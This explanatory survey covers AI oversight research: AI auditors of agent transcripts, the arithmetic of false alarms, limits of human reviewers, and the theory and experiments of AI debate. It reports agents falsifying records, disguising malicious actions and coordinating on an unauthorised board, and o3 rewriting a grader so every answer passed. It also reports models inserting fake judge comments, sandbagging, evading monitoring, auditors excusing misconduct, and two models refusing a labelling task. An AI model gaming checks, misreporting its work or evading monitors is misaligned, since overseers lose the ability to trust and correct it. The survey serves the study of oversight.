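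The agents also tended to give favourable accounts of the behaviour they reviewed. In one case, an agent in the incident had disguised a malicious action with a harmless description, and the AI-written summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators asked another AI agent to review the case, it suggested that the summary might have overstated the problem, partly because the offending agent had approval from "the board". This was an unauthorised message board that the agents in the incident were using to coordinate their actions.

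METR found no case in which one of its AI readers lied, but its investigators doubt they would have noticed. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was partly investigating itself. More than 7% of the transcripts contained some entries that the agents had falsified. The ones METR found were small and easy to spot, but an overseer that works only from records can be misled by any falsification it misses.

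### Testing AI auditors against human labels

METR's investigators had no list of the actual problems, so they could not tell how many their AI readers had missed. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on records that people had already labelled for misconduct. The records came from MALT, a dataset METR had built from transcripts of advanced models working on software and AI research tasks. In October 2025, METR had people label some of these transcripts and then tested whether AI auditors would identify the same cases. Hall and Thompson repeated the test with two of the original auditors, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They also added a second dataset, of risky behaviour by agents working for real users.

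Hall and Thompson compared the auditors with the threshold for flagging a transcript set so that they wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent ones. At that threshold, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's real ability).

One of the easy cases came from OpenAI's o3 model, which had to write code to solve a programming-contest problem. The model found that it shared some code with the grader and changed the scoring function so that every answer would pass. It wrote in its reasoning that the official scorer would now treat every submission as correct. Every auditor recognised this as reward hacking.

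The sandbagging cases were more artificial. Researchers typically created them by telling a model to sabotage a task and then removing any mention of the instruction from its written reasoning. A model following such an instruction may leave different traces from one with its own reason to hide an ability, so the 80% figure may not apply to real cases.

Other experiments have given very different results, which seem to depend heavily on how well the misconduct is hidden. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) report that one team at the UK AI Security Institute and its partners trained models to hide their abilities, and a second team could not reliably tell them from ordinary models. By contrast, Anthropic reports that a person working with an AI auditing agent identified three openly sabotaging models and did not wrongly accuse either of two harmless ones.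 Later models may also be harder to audit. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

A strong model can also be useless as an auditor if it refuses the task. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect different instructions would have got the models to comply, but they kept METR's wording so the studies would remain comparable.

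Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not practical where it is essential to catch nearly every case, because making them more sensitive produces too many false alarms. They think the same auditors are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The auditors suit the second use better because misconduct may be rare.

### Why an accurate auditor can be wrong most of the time

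Suppose a company has 100,000 records of agents' work, 100 of which contain serious misconduct. Its auditor flags 98% of the bad records and 2% of the 99,900 innocent ones. That produces 98 correct flags and 1,998 false ones, so fewer than 5% of the 2,096 flags are correct.

The auditor's error rate is low, but innocent records outnumber bad ones by 999 to 1. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Hall and Thompson used, the same records would produce nearly 5,000 false alarms. If a person needed ten minutes to check each flag, checking all 2,096 would take about 350 hours. That person would dismiss about twenty false alarms for each real case, and similar repetition wore down the testers in Anthropic's experiment.

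The auditor's flags are more reliable when misconduct is more common. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports a study by the AI research organisation Transluce of 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. About 2% contained severe cases of agents evading monitoring, and about 2% severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If 2% of the company's records were bad, the same auditor would flag 1,960 bad records and 1,960 good ones, so half of its flags would be correct.

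A second tier can help when misconduct is rare. The next table shows the effect of adding a second reviewer, with the same error rates as the first, to the earlier case with 100 bad records.

| Arrangement | Bad records flagged | Innocent records flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One auditor | 98 | 1,998 | 5% |
| A second reviewer rechecks the flags and makes independent mistakes | 96 | 40 | 71% |
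| A second reviewer rechecks the flags but repeats half the false alarms | 96 | 1,019 | 9% |
| Two auditors read everything independently, and either can flag a record | almost 100 | 3,956 | 2% |

If the two AI reviewers make independent mistakes, rechecking reduces the person's work from about 350 hours to 23 but misses about two more bad records. Most of the benefit disappears if the second reviewer flags the same innocent records as the first, which is likely when both use similar models or when the second sees only the first's summary. In METR's investigation, the second AI agent judged the malicious action even less suspicious than the first had, so a company that required both to agree that an action was suspicious could have dismissed a real case.

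Rechecking also doesn't catch the two bad records that the first auditor missed. To find those, the second auditor has to read everything, and the company has to accept almost twice as many false alarms. A second tier can therefore save people's time or miss fewer problems, but not both. Similarly, the clinic's final model could read every opinion about a case, but it could not correct the recruiter's mistake of leaving out the right specialist.

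Estimating how common misconduct is does not require finding every case. If an auditor catches a share d of bad records and wrongly flags a share f of innocent ones, the company can estimate the true rate from the share it flags:

estimated rate = (share flagged − f) / (d − f)

In the example, the auditor flags 2.096% of all records. Subtracting the expected 2% of false alarms and dividing by 96% gives the correct figure of 0.1%. This supports Hall and Thompson's view, but only if the company knows the false-alarm rate precisely. If the false-alarm rate were actually 2.1%, the same calculation would give about 0.2%, twice the true figure. If 2% of the records were bad, the same error would raise the estimate only from 2% to 2.1%. AI auditors are therefore much better at measuring common misconduct than the rare, serious kind. The company would also need a reference set of transcripts that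 people had labelled carefully, and would have to check that its own records resembled them.

### What can the people at the top still do?

Even after a second tier has removed most of the false alarms, a person has to decide whether the remaining alarms are real. A study by Kim and colleagues gives some reason for optimism. Feedback from clinicians raised their system's accuracy in medical triage from 40% to 60%, correcting some of its mistakes without spoiling its correct answers. But the clinicians were working in their own field, and a hierarchy is most useful when the work is too difficult or too plentiful for such experts.

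Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied people judging an AI system's answers. They first reanalysed earlier research in which a simple method had seemed to help people oversee a model. They suggest that the gains probably came in part from people answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest.

Correcting a model only when you know better, and accepting everything else, can look like successful oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right 80% of the time on every kind of question. Together they get 86% right, which is better than either would do alone, but nobody has checked the model's answers to the 70% of questions the person doesn't know. If the model stops making mistakes on the questions the person does know, the person adds nothing. Recchia and colleagues conclude that this strategy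 fails as models become more capable.

Recchia and colleagues then tested simple oversight methods in two experiments and found no overall advantage in either. In the main experiment, people in both the oversight and control groups researched the questions online and became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were wrong. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, could explain this. Someone who starts from the system's answer may search for support and stop after finding some. Giving a tired reviewer more time is therefore not a complete remedy, because the reviewer may use it this way and approve the same mistakes more confidently.

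Recchia and colleagues say that their null results apply only to the methods they tested and are weak evidence about scalable oversight in general. They want researchers to check whether a method beats simply trusting the model, and whether it still does with harder questions and more capable models.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising AI can make people worse at supervising it. Users of agents must pursue their own goals while checking each action, following a plan they did not write and reading more than they can absorb. They cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.

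The longer-term problem is that operators practise less as a machine takes over more of a job, and they know less about what is happening when they suddenly have to step in. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of automated systems to weaker skills and less critical thinking, and add that novices may never learn enough to become competent overseers. The models could also get worse, because developers train them on human feedback. If tired people approve poor work, training can reward the models for producing more of it.

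They recommend that developers make agents pause at important points and design displays that help people understand what an agent is doing. They also recommend that organisations using agents rotate reviewers, teach them to notice fatigue, and give them regular practice at doing the work themselves. The audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose could show whether such practice is working.

Mitchell and colleagues draw on other people's studies, and the evidence is uneven. Anthropic's experiment with professional testers supports their point about fatigue, but it covered only single sessions, so it could not show a lasting loss of skill. Kim and colleagues' study of clinicians shows that experts can still improve a system's decisions when it refers suitable cases to them. But the study does not refute the warning about skills, because it tested doctors who were already trained and did not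 follow them through years of relying on such a system.

Better reviewers would not settle who must act on their findings. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, objects to describing the Hugging Face incident as agents "going rogue", because this draws attention away from OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made it possible. Singh and Passi use the term "delegated discretion" for the freedom a company gives an agent to choose how to do its work. On this view, outside evaluators need to examine the company's choices as well as the agents' behaviour, and the company must be obliged to respond. METR's investigators had unusually extensive access to the agents' records, but their assignment did not cover OpenAI's plans for fixing the problem.

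## Why might a contest between two AI systems bring out the truth?

An overseer in a hierarchy gains nothing by finding a fault, and the AI readers in METR's investigation tended to excuse what they reviewed. Debate gives a second system a reason to look harder for the first one's errors, because it wins by exposing them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the scheme. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and each system is trained to win as often as it can.

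### The premises of the argument

The two systems need opposed rewards, so that neither gains by letting the other's mistakes pass. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems whenever both are honest. They rejected this because nobody can define honesty in advance, so the systems could collude on a consistent set of lies. Opposed rewards don't force either system to defend a falsehood, because each chooses its own answer and both may choose the same one.

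The opponent also has to be about as capable as the system it challenges, or it will miss its cleverest lies. Self-play meets this requirement because the same model plays both sides.

The judge must be able to settle small disputes but need not be able to answer the original question. Suppose the question is where the judge should go on holiday, and one system proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination. Each system picks its strongest point at each turn, so a single line of argument gives evidence about all the arguments that neither system made. Similarly, a beginner at the board game Go can't judge a professional's move but can count the score at the end of the game.

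Finally, lying must be harder than refuting a lie. An opponent can refute a false story by disproving any one part of it, so the liar has to defend every part. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and say that only experiments can show where it holds. If it holds, a system that lies can expect to lose to an equally able opponent. Honesty on both sides is then an equilibrium, because neither system can gain by switching to lying.

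### A ledger of 1,024 entries

Suppose a company's ledger has 1,024 entries and the judge has time to look at only one. An AI system, the bookkeeper, reports a total of $500,900, but the true total is $500,000. A second system, the challenger, has added up the entries and disputes the figure.

The bookkeeper must now give a subtotal for each half of the ledger, and it gives $260,000 for the first 512 entries and $240,900 for the last 512. The judge checks only that the two subtotals add up to the stated total. They do, but since the total is false, at least one subtotal must be false. The challenger disputes the second half, because those entries actually add up to $240,000. The bookkeeper then splits that half in two and gives a subtotal for each part.

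Every round halves the number of entries in dispute, so after ten rounds only one is left. The bookkeeper says this entry is $1,000. The judge opens the ledger, reads $100, and awards the debate to the challenger. The judge has done ten small additions and looked up one entry.

The bookkeeper could have moved the error to a different entry, but it had to commit to both subtotals before the challenger chose between them. It could not have removed the error without contradicting a figure it had already given. If it had stated the true total, every later subtotal could have been true too, and the challenger would have lost whichever half it chose. The bookkeeper's best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start.

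### Questions that a limited judge can settle

The number of rounds grows very slowly with the size of the ledger. A million entries need about 20 rounds, and 2^300 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, need 300. Nobody has to write out the whole ledger, as long as the judge can work out any single entry. Irving and colleagues give the example of counting the primes up to some enormous limit. The systems repeatedly halve the range until one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime.

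This is an example of a general result about a class of problems called PSPACE. The class contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. Adding up a ledger takes little memory, for example, because a clerk needs to remember only the running total and the current place, even if the ledger is too long to read in a lifetime. PSPACE also includes finding perfect play in a board game with a limited number of moves, and simulating a physical process for an astronomical number of steps, provided that a description of its state stays small.

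A judge working alone can answer only questions that take a reasonable amount of time. With help from one untrusted system, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as a route through every town. Adding a second system lets the judge test whether the first can make a statement that holds up against every possible reply. A longer debate also tests whether the first system can answer each reply, and then each reply to its answers. Irving and colleagues prove that debate can settle every question in PSPACE if both systems play perfectly and the number of turns can grow with the length of the question.

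They present the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve every problem in the class. The result shows that a judge's limited ability need not, in principle, limit what the judge can supervise. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, doubt that computing power is the right advantage to study, because even a very advanced AI probably couldn't solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. Its advantage over people is more likely to come from what it has learned about the world, which can be hard to lay out in steps.

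### A flaw that neither side can find

The challenger won the ledger debate because it could identify which half was false. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper claims all 1,024 entries record genuine payments, but one is fake. The judge can check any single payment by telephoning the supplier. Both systems have studied thousands of ledgers and can detect from the overall pattern of the figures that one payment is fake. But the pattern doesn't show which one, and neither system can explain the pattern to the judge in steps the judge could check.

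The bookkeeper says that every payment in the first half is genuine, and so is every payment in the second half. The challenger knows that one of these statements is false but has to guess which. It must guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the fake payment, a 1 in 1,024 chance. In the other 1,023 cases, the judge telephones a supplier, learns that the payment is genuine, and rewards the bookkeeper even though it lied.

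The judge can't solve this by believing the challenger, because a dishonest challenger could make the same accusation against a clean ledger. In both cases, one system says everything is in order, the other says there is a flaw somewhere, and the payment they end on is almost always genuine. The judge would have to telephone 922 suppliers to have a 90% chance of finding a single fake.

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) named this the obfuscated arguments problem. People playing the dishonest side in the researchers' practice debates had often built such arguments. The liar supports its answer with a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. It then supports that claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the liar is either defending something true or relying on many false claims that nobody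 has spotted.

For example, a quick test can show that a very large number has factors without finding any of them. A liar can still claim that the number has no factors below some point and none above it. To know which claim to attack, the challenger would have to find a factor, which is far harder than running the test. Barnes and Christiano think a judge could learn to distrust this trick. The physics questions in their practice debates worried them more, where they could not tell dishonest arguments from honest ones.

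The PSPACE result still holds, because a perfect player could investigate every payment itself. But real systems have limited computing power, and Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust their arguments only when a random search would probably expose any error that makes the argument fail. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that it fails only when many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them. The same problem affects iterated amplification, which also relies on breaking a question into parts.

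### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removes the guessing. Under its rules, the bookkeeper must first write out its whole case in steps that a person could judge. For the ledger, it would file the evidence for each of the 1,024 payments. The challenger then goes through all of it and names one step as false, and the judge checks only that step.

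The method is "doubly efficient" because the work is manageable for both the judge and the honest debater. The honest debater can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the case is. A developer could therefore train a model to write long contracts, in which a misplaced comma can cost millions, by having people read only a few sentences from each.

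The paper also covers judgements on which people disagree. Suppose a system is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes a study as clearly flawed. It must estimate what share of people would agree, say three in four. If the challenger objects, human raters look at the study, and the system wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to its estimate. The honest side wins at least 60% of the time, provided that small changes in people's judgements don't greatly alter the final answer. The number of judgements needed grows with the square of the answer's sensitivity to such changes. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable.

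These rules also fix a weakness that Irving and colleagues had admitted. When a simulation involves chance, a liar could choose a series of events that are each plausible but together almost impossible. In the 2023 scheme, each debater supplies a random number and the sum determines what happens, so neither can choose the outcome.

The paper also explains why the judge needs two systems. Computer scientists have long known how one untrusted system can prove any PSPACE claim to a limited checker, but those methods need a precise mathematical definition of the problem. Nobody has the code for human judgement, and the general theorems fail when a checker can only ask for a person's verdict. Competition between two systems makes up for this. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) shows that one system can be enough in some special cases, for example when the final answer would stay the same despite errors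 in a small share of the human judgements.

The drawback of doubly-efficient debate is that an AI has to write out the full case. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that the version a person could check may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The debaters would then have to explore only part of the case, which brings back the problem of choosing which part.

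### How little the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate how much of a debate the judge must read. They count in bits, each of which is a single yes or no. One debater writes down the result of every step in a computation, and the other gives the address of a step that it says is wrong. An address of ten bits can pick out any one of 1,024 steps, just as ten choices between left and right picked out one ledger entry. The judge reads the address and then three more bits, which are the result of that step and its two inputs. The total for a computation of s steps is

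bits read = log₂(s) + 3

or 13 bits for 1,024 steps and about 23 for a million. The paper proves that every problem debate can efficiently settle needs only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. If the answer depends on every bit of the input, no method can do better than log₂ of that length.

The paper estimates that an input of a million bits takes around 20 queries. That is closer to a minimum than a typical number, since by the formula a computation of a trillion steps could take up to 43. Either number is tiny compared with the work being checked. But the result assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it doesn't apply when a challenger can't find the flaw. Reading a bit is also much easier than deciding whether a study has a serious fault.

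### Asking for probabilities

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the challenger an easier job. It becomes an estimator, which only has to say how likely each claim is to be true. The other system, the prover, has to show where those estimates are wrong. A debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim at issue is true.
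2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and then breaks the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. The prover earns a reward if these new estimates show that it named the direction of the error correctly, and pays a penalty if they show that it was wrong.
4. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and the two systems repeat the process with that claim.
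5. At the end, a person judges a claim directly, and the prover wins or loses points according to how far the estimate was from the truth.

In the ledger with one fake payment, the estimator can give each half an equal chance of containing the fake. The prover can't exploit this, because it can't locate the fake either. After ten rounds, the estimator gives the chosen payment a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being genuine. If the prover claims that this is too low, it gains 1/1,024 of a point if the payment is genuine and loses 1,023/1,024 of a point if it is the fake. On average the prover gains nothing, so obfuscation no longer helps it.

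However, a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities when an honest prover has a clean ledger, and the prover then gains only 1/1,024 of a point for being right. Training would need on the order of a thousand debates to detect this advantage. Prover-estimator debate therefore works well only for stable arguments, in which small doubts about the parts cannot add up to a large doubt about the whole.

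The paper measures an argument's stability with a number, ρ (rho), where a lower ρ means a more stable argument. If each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then the main conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong, even if the errors are arranged in the most damaging way.

| Argument | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,024 payments are genuine | 1 of the 1,024 payments | 1,024 |
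| Most of 99 studies support a drug, and 50 do | 1 of the 50 supporting studies | 50 |
| Most studies support a drug, and two-thirds do | A quarter of the supporting studies | 4 |

Splitting the ledger into halves doesn't make the argument more stable. Each split has a ρ of only 2, but over ten rounds these values multiply to 1,024 again.

The paper proves that an honest prover with a stable argument can win against any estimator, provided it can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. It also proves that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without much more computing power. This second guarantee holds even when the prover's argument is unstable, so instability makes the method reject some true claims but doesn't help dishonest provers. Similarly, a code reviewer who can't find a bug can still say the code looks doubtful, and the programmer then has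 to supply enough tests to make it convincing.

The guarantee against dishonest provers holds only on average over many questions, so the judge may still be wrong about a particular one. The computation the estimator needs grows very quickly with the number of claims it has to consider at once. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it. Ordinary training would have to find such an estimator another way.

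Many true claims also have no stable argument. For example, one wrong step can invalidate a long mathematical proof. The paper suggests that debaters could write mathematical claims as proofs that a computer can check, and debate only the claims that need human judgement. A 2025 version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. Three computer scientists found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 version.

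### Sampling the evidence

The same three scientists worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler successor, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The first system breaks its claim into smaller ones and says which of them are true. The second system can object that the argument is too sensitive to single errors, and if the objection is correct, the first system loses at once. Otherwise the second system picks one of the smaller claims at random, favoring the more important ones, and the debate continues on that claim.

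Suppose the first system says that two-thirds of the published studies support its claim. If a majority actually don't, at least a quarter of the studies it counted must be miscounted, so the second system can pick one at random and find an error at least a quarter of the time, without knowing in advance which studies are wrong. If the first system says that only 50 of 99 studies support its claim, one miscounted study could change the result, and the second system can reject the argument as too sensitive.

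With a ρ of 4 at each level and three levels of argument, a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie. Running 191 debates raises that minimum to 95%. If every claim rests on 99 smaller ones, the whole argument contains 970,299 basic claims, but the judge has to check only one per debate.

The new guarantee covers every individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each system's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training more stable. But the new method accepts only the same stable arguments as before, so both methods avoid the obfuscated arguments problem for stable arguments and leave it in place for fragile ones. Li and colleagues prove that no method can need substantially fewer checks if it uses human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

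### What only experiments can show

The proofs assume that the judge's verdicts are right, or at least right on average. Irving and colleagues worried that judges may reject a sound argument because it contradicts something they already believe. Judges may also have to check a step in a proof without understanding most of its terms. Even occasional errors could do more harm in debate than in ordinary learning, where a system that sees the wrong answer in 1% of cases can eventually bring its own error rate close to 1%. In debate, the system sees only the judge's verdicts, and Lechner and colleagues constructed problems in which each wrong verdict leads to many mistakes. Nobody knows how often real questions have this structure.

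Training may also fail to find the honest strategy, even when one exists. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both systems become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any, and then lose to a system that starts lying again. Lechner and colleagues found problems that opposed debaters could never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters could learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Their cooperating debaters share the goal of finding the right answer, though, and debate is meant for systems that may not, so this result doesn't make cooperation the safer choice.

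It is also unclear how many real questions have stable arguments, or whether debaters that play well but not perfectly will stay honest. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even a correct verdict would not settle what else the arguments convey to the judge. Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, a simple test that needs no known answers. If the last statement always changes the judge's mind, the debate isn't working.

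## What happened when models were set against each other before a judge?

If a lie is harder to defend than to expose, a debate should help even a weak judge find the truth. Researchers first measured whether debates made judges more accurate. More recently, they have trained models to win debates and checked whether the models got better at their task or only at persuading the judge.

### Experiments up to 2024

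Many early experiments used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debaters could read the text and the judge could not, so the debaters had an advantage even if they were no cleverer than the judge. Researchers usually compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge decides whether to believe it.

In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could see, and that more persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate, consultancy and a judge working alone on a wider range of tasks. When judges could see everything the debaters saw, they did not consistently do better with debate than alone. Much of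 the earlier gain may therefore have come from debaters quoting the hidden text, which supplies missing facts but doesn't help a judge follow reasoning that is too difficult.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model to debate about texts the judge could not see. Michael recalls in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that an earlier judge had believed a lone AI about 90% of the time, so the team first trained a judge whose confidence better matched its accuracy. The trained debater used more evidence from the text and beat its earlier self in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy rose. However, the judge's decisions did not yet seem to depend on one side refuting the other, which is how debate is supposed to work.

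### Training a generator and a critic together

A judge that does well on one set of debates may do badly once the debaters have trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another model's verdict supplies the reward, so the method suits work that has no answer key. In a blog summary with the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton give the example of a coding agent, whose code should pass its tests and also be easy to maintain.

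The experiment used competition-style mathematics problems. The researchers knew the answers, but in the debate runs they used them only to measure progress. Each debate had four steps:

1. The generator reads a problem and writes a solution that ends in an answer.
2. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the answer is correct.
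4. The generator earns the share of votes in its favour, and the critic earns the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both roles and learned from both. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so the judge was soon grading a model that was better at math than it was.

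The researchers also ran the training without a critic. In another run, they based the reward on the true answers to estimate how well the model could do with a perfect judge.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
| True answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

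Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. The gain is only two percentage points and is based on four runs with a critic and three without. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate reached the higher peak, but describes this figure as overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

The difference after the peak is more important, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop training. A method that stays near its best accuracy is safer to run for too long. The two-player method was slower, though, because the researchers had to cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems.

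### How the judge lost touch with the truth

To follow reward hacking as it developed, Kenton and colleagues tracked how closely the judge's verdicts matched the real answers. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0.

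A judge can have fairly high accuracy yet barely distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 74 of the correct ones and 24 of the 25 wrong ones is right 75% of the time, but its correlation with the truth is only 0.08, so it gives a model little incentive to produce correct solutions. A judge that accepts 65 of the correct ones and only 5 of the wrong ones gives a much stronger incentive, with an accuracy of 85% and a correlation of 0.63.

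When the generator faced the judge alone, this correlation fell steadily. The generator had learned to insert fake comments from the judge or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also wrote in an authoritative tone, took shortcuts and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

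With a critic in the game, the correlation held steady for much longer. The generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it did not develop the impersonation trick. The researchers cannot fully explain which tricks the critic prevents, or why accuracy levels off below what true answers achieve.

Another of their experiments suggests why these tricks spread so quickly. When they trained the model on only a fifth of the problems, it exploited the judge sooner. Its tricks for pleasing the judge carried over to new problems more easily than the mathematics it learned. A trick that exploits one weakness in a judge may work on almost every problem, whereas a mathematical technique helps with only some of them.

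### Critics that exploited the judge

The critic earns reward by persuading the same fallible judge, so it can also learn to trick it. In the DeepMind team's first attempts, the critiques grew much longer during training, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. The judge tended to favour whichever model wrote more. If the critic always wins, the generator earns no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

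The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting points for any excess. The game stayed balanced at all three limits, although at 150 words the critic began using bold type and emphatic language and sometimes dominated. Kenton and colleagues think models trained to debate will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. However, even 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error to a judge who needs the explanation.

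The critic's standard instructions told it to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because the reward had overridden the instructions. It pointed out real gaps in the reasoning but also quibbled over the wording of problems, just as it did when the researchers told it to make the strongest case against every solution.

Reward also overrode a bad instruction. When the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers, its accuracy started much lower but recovered to about the usual peak, probably because it could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a mistake. This is a mild test, because a model that had learned to pursue a bad goal might not drop it as readily as one that had only been instructed to.

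In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) found that a critic gained a lasting advantage. They trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics with a weaker Llama model as the judge. Each turn could run to 768 tokens, several times what DeepMind allowed its critic. The critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct answers. In a longer version of the game, in which the critic also had the last word, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in its final turn.

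The generator still kept improving, and it did better than a model trained by consultancy. This may be because the training method compares the reward for each solution with the average for eight attempts at the same problem. A critic that lowers all eight scores by the same amount leaves the comparison unchanged, so better solutions can still score above the average. This would fail if the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected all eight outright.

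Wells and colleagues call their results "signs of life". The published curves come from a single run of each method, and they had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy. They attribute the critic's behaviour to two rules of their game. The critic was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution, and it always spoke last. A stronger judge slowed the problem but did not prevent it.

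### Judges that check and judges that defer

Some debates help a judge even without any training. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic decide whether to agree with a generator's answer, then asked a weaker judge whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the generator defended its answer and no critic responded.

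On programming problems, adding a critic raised the judge's accuracy by 7.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 9.7) when Qwen3.5-122B argued and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged. When Qwen3.5-35B argued and the much smaller Qwen3-4B judged, the gain was 0.6 points (−2.2 to 3.4), so the critic may have made no difference. On logic puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy as a judge rose 10.9 points when Opus 4.6 argued. Most of these improvements came from judges rejecting wrong answers they would otherwise have accepted.

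*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* proposes two conditions for a critic to help. The critic must be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. The weaker Qwen pair met neither condition on the programming problems. Its critic scored less than one point higher than the judge at classifying answers. The judge did its own checking in 61% to 67% of the correct verdicts reviewed under consultancy, but in only 25% to 53% of those reviewed with a critic. In the pairs where the critic helped, judges kept checking in at least 90% of such verdicts. The paper covers only five pairs of models, so this pattern is plausible but not yet established.

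The judge's recall, here the share of cases in which it reached the correct verdict, shows how much depended on the critic:

| Critic and judge | Critic right | Critic wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 90.3% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 87.5% | 46.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 77.5% | 52.2% |

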